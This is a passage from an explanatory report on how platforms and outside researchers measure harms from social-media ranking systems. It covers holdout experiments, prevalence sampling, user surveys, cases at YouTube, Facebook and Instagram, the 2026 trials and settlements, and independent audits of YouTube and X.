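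A Facebook experiment with notifications shows why the length of a test matters. Facebook sent one group of users only the notifications it judged relevant and sent another group the usual number. Sigerson and colleagues, citing Meta's own account from 2022, report that time spent on Facebook fell at first in the group with fewer notifications, but after a year was higher than in the comparison group. A two-week test scored on time spent would have led Facebook to reject a change that the company later presented as good for both satisfaction and use. Meta had an obvious interest in reporting this result, and one experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

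Facebook also ran a holdout in the opposite direction, removing some of the ranking terms that penalise low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more content views, but after two years they were less active than other users. Measuring the value of the protections this way meant giving some users worse feeds for two years.

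Even a very long holdout can be inconclusive. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment in which a random group saw no advertisements, and finds no significant difference in users' welfare. In Britain, the plausible range for the difference ran from a loss to a gain of more than a tenth of the average. Collis suggests that the benefits of advertisements may cancel out their costs, and notes that the experiment measures only direct effects on consumers.

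To maintain a holdout, engineers have to keep the old experience working, and the company gives up whatever the held-out users would have gained. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies therefore tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes, and teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large. As a result, long experiments are an unrepresentative sample with few clearly bad changes. Many also measure a whole sequence of changes, because staff keep adding features to the treatment and the model keeps learning even when nobody modifies it.

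### Counting harmful views

Both kinds of experiment need a measure of harm. User reports are a poor one, because many people don't report harmful posts and some have gone looking for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates prevalence every day instead:

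prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

Pinterest can't label everything that users see, so it labels a sample. Since violations are rare, it samples risky items more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 1% of a day's views as risky and the platform samples those at ten times the usual rate. In a sample of 10,900 items, about 1,000 are flagged and 9,900 are not. Labellers find 50 violations among the flagged items and 5 among the rest. The raw rate is 55 in 10,900, or 0.5%, which is far too high because flagged items are overrepresented. Each was ten times as likely to be sampled, so it should count for a tenth as much. The corrected rate is (5 + 5) / (100 + 9,900), or 0.1%. A plain sample of the same size would have contained about 11 violations rather than 55, and the estimate would have been less certain.

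Pinterest calculates a range of uncertainty around each estimate and breaks the estimates down by country, age of content and part of the app. If prevalence moves by more than a set amount in a week, the system alerts staff. A large language model labels the content, after Pinterest has checked its decisions against those of human experts. Dobi and colleagues say this takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review and costs less than a tenth as much, making daily measurement practical.

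Labelling errors matter more than one might expect. If r is the share of real violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of acceptable items it wrongly marks as violations, then:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.1% of content is harmful, and the labeller catches 90% of it (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content (f), the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. A small rise in f would look like a surge in harmful content, so when an alert goes off, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the most influential ones to human experts. The labeller is also a model, and Pinterest has already replaced it with newer ones. Dobi and colleagues warn that its behaviour can drift, so they keep testing it against human labels.

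Some harms are too rare even for this. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describes a large network where prevalence can be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A plain sample of 10,000 views would contain about one violation at the higher rate and usually none at the lower. On many days the network's labellers found no violations even in carefully chosen samples, so the system reported the top of the plausible range for prevalence.

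Prevalence measures how much harm users saw, including harm from posts that the company's moderation missed, but it doesn't identify the cause. If it rises in a week with 20 launches and an election, the team needs other evidence to explain the rise. Howard and colleagues illustrate other limits with YouTube's version, the "violative view rate". It doesn't measure severity, so child sexual abuse material that circulates among a few users barely affects it. It also depends on how human labellers interpret the rules, and they often disagree.

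An average also doesn't show whether a few users see most of the violating posts. A prevalence of 0.1% could mean that everyone sees one violating post in a thousand, or that one user in a hundred sees one in every ten posts and everyone else sees none. Prevalence also covers only what the company's rules prohibit. Much of the outrage that Facebook's 2018 change rewarded probably broke no rule, so it would not have raised prevalence.

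### Asking users

Surveys can capture experiences that labellers can't judge from a post. A message may look harmless but be part of a harassment campaign that its target recognises. Meta's continuing TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. In one 2020 experiment, Instagram compared users who had received its recent changes with a holdout group that had not. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the changes had not made bullying less common, but the people who reported it described it as less severe, an improvement that an estimate of prevalence would not have shown.

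Platforms also ask a random sample of users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time, and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. The wording matters a great deal. Participants at the workshop often got a different answer when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people.

Broad questions about satisfaction or well-being rarely detect an effect. Large changes to ranking have typically moved such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread between people). By the rule above, a company would need 6,400 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.05, and 160,000 to detect one of 0.01. A Facebook document from 2020 concluded that measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

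In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average effect on the people who answered is unlikely. In a separate holdout test that year, the change increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%.

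These results don't necessarily conflict with Facebook's surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many users thought their feeds had got worse. A survey repeated over time reflects everything that has changed, including what publishers post, while a holdout measures only the difference between two groups reading posts from the same publishers.

### What randomised groups miss

Suppose a new ranking directly raises each user's exposure to hostile posts by 5%. Publishers notice that hostile posts now get more exposure and produce 20% more of them. Publishers and political parties said they felt pressure to respond in this way after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. People with the new ranking then see 1.05 × 1.20 = 1.26 times as much hostility as before. People in the holdout, who keep the old ranking, see 1.20 times as much because they follow the same publishers. The experiment measures a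 5% increase when the full increase is 26%, and a larger holdout would only measure the 5% more precisely. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, and that many publishers report effects that experiments on individual users do not capture.

Users affect one another in the same way. Huszár and colleagues point out that Twitter's chronological group read tweets that people in the ranked group had shared, and conclude that their figures probably understate the full effect of ranking.

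Continuous retraining gives the test groups another way to affect each other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect when the old and new rankings keep training on one shared pool of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new ranking that shows people more recent posts. The old ranking learns from their clicks which recent posts are good, and it improves without the risk of showing those posts to its own users first. The measured difference between the two rankings is then wrong.

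Brennan and colleagues found signs of this in a large commercial recommender. Its engineers boosted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, users engaged more with that content in countries where past viewing closely matched that of the boosted countries. Similar countries may also share tastes and news, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Each remedy that Brennan and colleagues examine has a drawback. Engineers can train each ranking only on data from its own group, but both models then learn from less data, which may degrade one more than the other. They can also split the content so that each group sees a different half, but each ranking then has less to offer. Randomising whole countries, or clusters of similar users, keeps more of the data intact. It might also capture part of the response from publishers whose audience is mostly in one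 country. But there are fewer than about 200 countries to randomise, and they differ in many other ways.

No study design can detect a harm that nobody chose to measure. Howard and colleagues quote an assessment that companies have "sole discretion" over which metrics they report and how they calculate them. Averages can hide even a measured harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and that diet videos harmless to most people may hurt someone with an eating disorder. Staff can find such an effect only if they think to check that group and can identify its members.

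If a platform keeps good records of a holdout group, researchers can use it to answer some questions that come up later. Twitter set up its chronological group when it launched a product and used it to improve the ranking. Four years later, researchers were able to use the group to study political bias because Twitter had logged which tweets people saw. But by then it was too late to ask those users how they had felt about politics in 2016.

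## What did platforms do with what they measured?

Measuring a harm reduces it only if staff find the cause and someone with authority changes the system. In some cases, platforms did not measure the harm. In others, engineers measured it but could not find the cause. Sometimes staff found the cause but the company left it in place, as Facebook largely did when Zuckerberg declined to remove the downstream term from the ranking of all content. Most of the documented cases involve Meta, probably because so many of its internal papers have leaked or surfaced in court.

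### YouTube's borderline videos

In one case, YouTube measured a problem, acted on it and published a result. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included a phony miracle cure for a serious illness and the claim that the earth is flat. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its content and that the videos would stay on the site.

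Outside evaluators, including doctors, judged videos, and a machine learning system applied their judgements on a larger scale. In December, the online video news site Tubefilter (2019) quoted YouTube as saying that it had made more than 30 changes since January, and that watch time of this content "coming from non-subscribed recommendations" in the United States had fallen by 70% on average. YouTube was then extending the system to eight other countries.

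That figure covers only viewing that began when YouTube recommended a video from a channel the viewer did not subscribe to. It leaves out viewing that began with subscriptions, searches or links on other sites. *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the South China Morning Post, described a 70% cut in the time American viewers spent on borderline videos, which is a much larger claim. For example, if Americans watched 100 million hours of such videos a year, 40 million of them might come through recommendations from channels they did not follow. Cutting those 40 million hours by 70% would remove 28 million hours, or 28% of the total.

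YouTube also decides which videos count as borderline. If it used the same system to find and count these videos, its measurement would miss any that the system failed to recognise. With a system that recognised 80% of borderline viewing and left recommendations of the rest unchanged, a measured fall of 70% would be a true fall of 56%. YouTube also said it had made hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the previous year, and uploads and viewers' interests change over time. Comparing January with December would include the effects of all these changes, which a holdout would exclude. Outside researchers later made their own measurements.

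The decision also put little of YouTube's US viewing at risk, because borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of watch time there. Removing Facebook's downstream term, by contrast, risked lowering the company's main metric.

### The ranking failure at Facebook

Facebook normally demotes posts that outside fact-checkers have found dubious. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed and found that the ranking system was instead promoting these posts, raising their views by as much as 30% worldwide. They could not find the root cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. These details come from an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*.

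The engineers called the episode a "massive ranking failure". Facebook's systems also failed to demote nudity, violence and Russian state media properly, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*. The company had still not fixed the fault when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, although Smith (2022), in *'Massive ranking failure' meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation*, reports that Facebook treated it as a high priority.

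The internal report estimated that the failure exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks", Facebook's term for problems such as misinformation and abuse. The share of views that were actually harmful could have been much smaller. For example, if one view in a thousand normally went to a post that Facebook meant to demote, a 30% rise would make it 1.3 in a thousand.

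Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said the coverage "vastly overstated" the bug, which had "no meaningful, long-term impact on problematic content", according to TechHQ. The Weekend Leader's *Facebook bug exposed entire News Feed to 'integrity risks'* (2022) quotes the company as saying it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. The five occasions fit the engineers' account of repeated flare-ups. The two accounts differ mainly over the size of the increases, and a 30% peak in some weeks can average out to a small increase over five months. Meta did not publish the metrics that would settle the disagreement.

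The bug dated from 2019, according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), so it was in the system for at least 21 months before anyone noticed an effect. It may have done nothing until some other change triggered it, or it may have increased views of harmful posts by too little for staff to notice. Once the effect was noticeable, it would have been hard to trace because it came and went. An engineer who disabled a suspect component during a lull would see no difference, and one who did so just before a lull might think she had found the cause.

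A holdout group of users whose feeds had no demotions, like the one Facebook had already run for some of its penalties on low-quality content, could have given an earlier and clearer alarm. While demotions work, the holdout group sees more of the targeted posts than everyone else. If the demotions fail, that gap closes or reverses. A busy news week might raise misinformation in both groups, but it would not close the gap. Engineers would still have had to find the faulty code, but knowing that the demotions had failed would have narrowed their search.

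### What Instagram's users reported

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He came back partly because his teenage daughter and her friends were receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram, and reporting them had achieved nothing. His team created a recurring survey, Bad Emotional Experience Feedback (BEEF). According to The Record, it asked roughly 238,000 users what had happened to them in the previous seven days.

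Béjar found that 51% of Instagram users had had a "bad or harmful experience" in the previous week, Michigan Public (2023) reported. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. According to Rappler, Meta's researchers first estimated a higher share and then revised it down to 13%, so the figure depends a good deal on the analysis. The 51% is harder to interpret, because "bad or harmful" can cover anything from a rude comment to a threat.

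Meta's public reports, by contrast, give low prevalence figures for harmful content. A low prevalence and a high rate of bad experiences can both be accurate. If violating posts are spread evenly among users, then:

share of users who see at least one = 1 − (1 − prevalence)^(views per week)

At a prevalence of 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, about 39% of people with 1,000 views a week would see violating content at least once that week (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The actual share would be lower, because the violating views would cluster among fewer people.

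The arithmetic explains only part of the gap. Prevalence also leaves out content that breaks no rules, and a sample of feed views would not include an advance sent in a private message. Béjar also found that only 2% of the users who reported harmful posts saw them taken down. Either Instagram's reviewers missed many violations or its rules didn't cover most of what upset people, and the 2% figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

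On the day that Haugen testified to Congress in the autumn of 2021, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg about his daughter's experiences and his own concerns, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *A Meta engineer saw his own child face harassment on Instagram* (2023). He also presented evidence to Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, and to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Béjar says his warnings went unheeded, and he told the Senate about them in November 2023. Meta answered that "countless people inside and outside of Meta" worked every day to keep young people safe online. Instagram had taken some account of users' reports, using surveys to judge some of its changes, including those that made bullying less severe in a 2020 experiment.

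Béjar's proposed remedy would have changed the ranking itself. He told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2023) that Instagram should let a teenager say "this content is not for me" and use the answer to train its other systems. In effect, the model would learn to predict discomfort as well as likes. He did not expect this to cost Meta much revenue. An A/B test could have measured the effects on revenue and on teenagers, although it would not have covered advances made in private messages.

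### The deactivation study

Lawyers for US school districts suing Meta say the company stopped research when the results were unwelcome. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that the company started Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social interactions. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in the districts' filing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

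The filing says Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff member privately insisted that the findings were valid, according to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Firstpost reports that another asked whether the company might look like tobacco firms that had known cigarettes were harmful and kept it secret. Meta said it had stopped the study because the methods were flawed and that it had long worked to protect teenagers, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*, which summarises a Reuters report.

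Meta's objection has some merit. Participants in a deactivation study know that they have quit, and someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for people may report feeling better because she expects to. Researchers can test for this, for example by checking whether the improvement appears only among participants who already distrusted Facebook. A flawed study is normally a reason to run a better one, and the filing alleges that Meta ended the work instead. However, the plaintiffs chose the quotations to help win a lawsuit.

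Even a perfect version of the study would not have shown engineers what to fix, because it compared using Facebook with not using it. The benefit might have come from avoiding the ranking, the notifications, or other people's photos. Facebook's 2018 holdout survey found no effect of the new ranking on general well-being, but this doesn't contradict the study, because everyone in that survey was still on Facebook. To find the cause, Meta would have had to test one component at a time, and it allegedly called off that kind of further work.

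### How the public found out

| Problem | When the company had the evidence | What the company did | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline videos on YouTube | January 2019 at the latest | Reduced recommendations | Company announcements, the same year |
| Failed demotions on Facebook | October 2021 | Fixed the fault in March 2022 | Leaked report, 31 March 2022 |
| Bad experiences on Instagram | Autumn 2021 at the latest | Little, according to Béjar | Press reports and Senate testimony, November 2023 |
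| Lower mood among Facebook users | 2020 | Ended the research, according to plaintiffs | Court filing, November 2025 |

YouTube's favorable results became public within the year, while the deactivation study became public only after about five years and a lawsuit. The public record is therefore a biased sample of what platforms measured. Companies announce their successes, and leaks and court cases expose some of their failures. A problem that a platform measured and then dropped would be missing from the record unless a leak or lawsuit exposed it.

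The failures also need different remedies. For Facebook's broken demotions, the company needed better tools to find the cause, because it acted once it knew the cause. For Instagram, it needed a measure of what users experienced, and then a willingness to act on it. The deactivation study is a mixed case, because Meta had evidence that the product as a whole lowered people's mood but did not know which part was responsible. The downstream term is the clearest case of a known cause left in place, so another survey would not have helped.

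### The 2026 trials

In 2026 American juries began deciding whether the companies were legally responsible for harm to young users. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and on 25 March a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The New Mexico jury concluded that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid information about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). The Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman identified as K.G.M. In June a judge refused to overturn that verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies say they plan to appeal.

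In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month and adopt other safeguards. He did not order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he thought he was barred from doing so by the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Meta said it would appeal.

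Four other states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August, with Béjar as the first witness. EPIC, a privacy organisation, said the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. Published totals for the settlement range from $17 billion to $18 billion over ten years, about $5 billion of which depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block on most of the apps overnight. The agreement leaves Meta's main ranking algorithms in place, though teenagers can choose a chronological feed, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement*.

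An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

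Béjar complained in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He approved of the section on checking users' ages because it sets goals and requires independent testing, and said Meta should be judged on effectiveness rather than effort. The agreement also requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta could meet that target for speed while still removing only 2% of what teenagers report.

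The verdicts are weak evidence about ranking. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not in one case rather than estimating an average effect on millions of users. The young plaintiffs also blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which can stay the same for years. A plaintiff who blamed the ranking would have to establish how it had ranked content for her on particular days, even though the company had long since retrained it.

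Meta lost again in October, when a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a separate case. A jury had decided that the company deceived Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). After the Los Angeles verdict, the plaintiffs in the next test cases settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, as *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. Meta and then Snap settled the second Los Angeles case between 30 October and 2 November, two days before opening statements.

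Settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from becoming public, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Mosseri testified in Oakland the day before Meta settled there, and Zuckerberg had not yet taken the stand. About 9,800 personal injury cases were still pending in November, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Florida rejected the states' settlement as too small, and its attorney general says he will take Meta to trial.

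## How have outside researchers tracked ranking systems without the platforms' help?

Researchers without leaked documents or the companies' help can study only what a ranking system shows on a screen. They can choose whose screen to record and how much to control what that user does, but they can't read the value formula or see which items the system considered and rejected.

### Recording a feed

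A sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user so that a researcher can record what the system shows it. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) used bots that logged in to YouTube from Virginia and watched 40 popular videos promoting a conspiracy theory, followed by 40 debunking it. The bots saved the recommendations beside each video and ran the same five searches after every second video. They waited 20 minutes after each search so that one search would not affect the next.

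Because the researchers chose every action, they could link changes in the recommendations to what a bot had watched. The share of recommended videos promoting 9/11 conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% after the first 40 videos, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. The first 40 videos made no significant difference for chemtrails or the flat earth. In a pilot study, bots with identical instructions shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so the team ran ten bots for each topic.

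Sock puppets don't watch YouTube the way people do. Data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records, captures real behaviour. European data protection law entitles people to request these records. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, cite a study of donated watch histories which found that people leave most TikTok videos before the end. A bot that watches every video in full therefore gives the ranking system signals that few people would. But researchers who use donated data can't set up a controlled comparison, and they see only volunteers and the actions that the platform recorded.

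A browser-extension panel records what users see. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, created RegretsReporter, an extension for volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The Markup, a news organisation, paid a panel to install Citizen Browser, which captured what Facebook showed them. A panel that runs for months can reveal a change soon after it reaches users, whereas a donated file arrives later. But browser tools don't cover phone apps, where many people do most of their scrolling. A rise in RegretsReporter reports could mean that volunteers had become quicker to complain, not that YouTube's recommendations had changed.

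| Method | What researchers control | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Every action, the location and the viewing history | How real people behave |
| Data donation | Almost nothing | Unrecorded actions, and people who don't volunteer |
| Browser panel | Who joins and what the tool captures | Phone apps, and the reasons for a change |
| Re-ranking extension | The order of posts in a real user's feed | Posts that the platform never sent |

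### Changing a live feed

Extensions can also rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The extension intercepted the user's For You feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order, which took about three seconds when the feed first opened. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

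For the first three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and, in a parallel experiment, added extra hostile posts to another group's feeds. Each experiment had a control group that saw X's feed unchanged. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and either effect could be close to zero.

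The two effects were about the same size even though the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other. The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions while people were scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference. The changes did not significantly affect time spent, reshares or likes, although a study of this size could miss small effects.

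The extension could work only with posts that X had already sent to someone. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. They also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and asked them to use X only in a web browser. The design has one large advantage for studying a system that keeps changing. If X altered its ranking during the experiment, both groups received the change, so the difference between them was still a fair estimate of the extension's effect, though not of the effect of X's own ranking.

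*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured those effects more directly by using a setting that X already offered. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Users moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their political views.

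This is probably because ranking had changed whom people followed. Users newly exposed to it began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds, which contain only accounts they follow, then had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. An experiment that switches a ranking off may therefore find no effect because users still follow the accounts they added while it was on. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and they had chosen it themselves.

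Because they ran the study without X's help, the researchers relied on most participants' own word about whether they had kept the assigned setting, and 85% said they mostly had. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, so their result may be an average over several rankings.

### Three explanations for one change

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term temporal validity for how well a finding made at one time holds later. Findings about feeds are especially likely to go out of date, because the ranking system studied may no longer exist when the study appears. Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* more than two years after their experiment, and they say the effects are specific to the platform and the period.

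A single audit can't show whether anything has changed. Researchers can repeat it to see whether its finding still holds, but a different result can have several causes. Suppose that one audit finds that 10% of the videos recommended on some topic promote a falsehood, and another finds 15% a year later. The ranking may have begun to favour such videos. Creators may instead have made more of them while the ranking stayed the same, or the second team may have labelled borderline videos more strictly, which could raise the figure even if neither the ranking nor the videos had changed.

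Researchers can test some of these explanations. If the first team published the recommendations it recorded, the second can relabel them by its own rules and see how much of the difference disappears. A count of new uploads on the topic gives a rough idea of whether the supply grew. But outsiders can't rerun last year's ranking system on this year's videos.

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose designing audits so that researchers can compare the same system at different times. Their method starts from a written scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed contains excessive content about self-harm. Auditors could then test the same scenario again after a platform says it has fixed the problem, although the videos on the platform may have changed by then.

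### YouTube's conspiracy videos

The longest of these repeated measurements began three months before YouTube's January 2019 announcement on borderline videos. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. Each day they started from the latest video on each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels, took the first 20 "watch next" recommendations for each, and kept the 1,000 most recommended videos. They gathered more than 8 million recommendations without logging in, so YouTube had no viewing history to personalise them.

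A classifier used each video's transcript, title, description, and comments to estimate how likely the video was to be conspiratorial. The team ignored videos with a likelihood of 0.5 or less and weighted recommendations of the rest by likelihood. For example, 100 recommendations of a video with a likelihood of 0.7 counted as 70 conspiratorial recommendations.

By this measure, almost 10% of recommendations were conspiratorial in late 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019, reaching 3% in early June. This is broadly consistent with YouTube's claim of a 70% fall in watch time from recommendations. But Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a version giving more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them. This figure reached its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose. By the end of the study it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the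 change.

The daily records also showed which channels were responsible. The ten channels that supplied the most conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 had accounted for more than 20% of such recommendations, but later accounted for less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. This suggests that YouTube had demoted particular channels, and that an audit that kept checking only the top channels from 2018 would have concluded that the effort had almost completely succeeded.

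Faddoul and colleagues offer three explanations for the rebound. Creators may have learned to get around the demotion, YouTube may have automated a manual process, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Daily measurements could show when the rebound happened but not which explanation was correct.

Keeping the method the same removed only one source of confusion. About 64% of the classifier's weight came from the comments and their tone, so the measured share could change if commenters wrote differently, even if the videos stayed the same. The study also missed personalised recommendations, so it can't show whether people who already watched conspiracy videos saw the same reduction.

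Tomlein and colleagues repeated a different audit, which Hussein and colleagues had carried out in mid-2019. They reran it in March 2021 on the same five topics, with the earlier team's videos, a subset of its searches and the same labels. Each video scored 1 if it promoted the conspiracy theory, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it was neutral or unrelated. The average could then run from −1 (all debunking) to 1 (all promoting). For the first six recommendations beside a video, the results were:

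| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | No |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 | No |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 | No |
| Moon landing | −0.08 | −0.32 | Yes, better |
| Vaccines | −0.28 | 0.00 | Yes, worse |

The average across all topics barely changed, from −0.07 to −0.04, although the researchers had expected an improvement because of YouTube's promises. Two large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average. For vaccines, the share of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9%, and the share promoting misinformation rose from 1% to 8%.

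The pandemic produced a flood of new videos about vaccines between the audits, so the vaccine result may not be entirely YouTube's failure. The team also found that a Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title had entered the results on that topic, and that one busy channel had influenced the flat-earth results. Tomlein and colleagues call such changes exogenous, as distinct from endogenous ones like a new algorithm or policy. They conclude that exogenous changes explain part of what they saw, but they don't estimate how much.

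The researchers also changed the original method. They ran ten bots per topic instead of one, had each watch 40 conspiracy videos instead of 20, and searched throughout the run instead of only at the end. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.815 among the people labelling the videos and 0.688 between them and the 2019 team. Some of the smaller differences between 2019 and 2021 could therefore be differences between labellers.

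The two YouTube studies appear to disagree, since Faddoul and colleagues found a large improvement and Tomlein and colleagues found little. Timing may explain part of the difference. Hussein and colleagues ran their audit in mid-2019, around the low point of the daily series and after YouTube had already acted. Both that audit and its 2021 repeat may therefore have measured the reduced level, in which case comparing them would miss the earlier fall. The two studies also covered different parts of YouTube. Faddoul and colleagues used logged-out requests from news channels, while Tomlein and colleagues used accounts that had deliberately watched conspiracy videos.

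### Engagement on X in July 2024

Researchers can also look for changes in a platform's public counts of views, likes and reposts. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) did this for X, whose owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024. They compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October and found that engagement rose suddenly around the endorsement. Their study covered more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent.

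| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for the other accounts | Musk's rise relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

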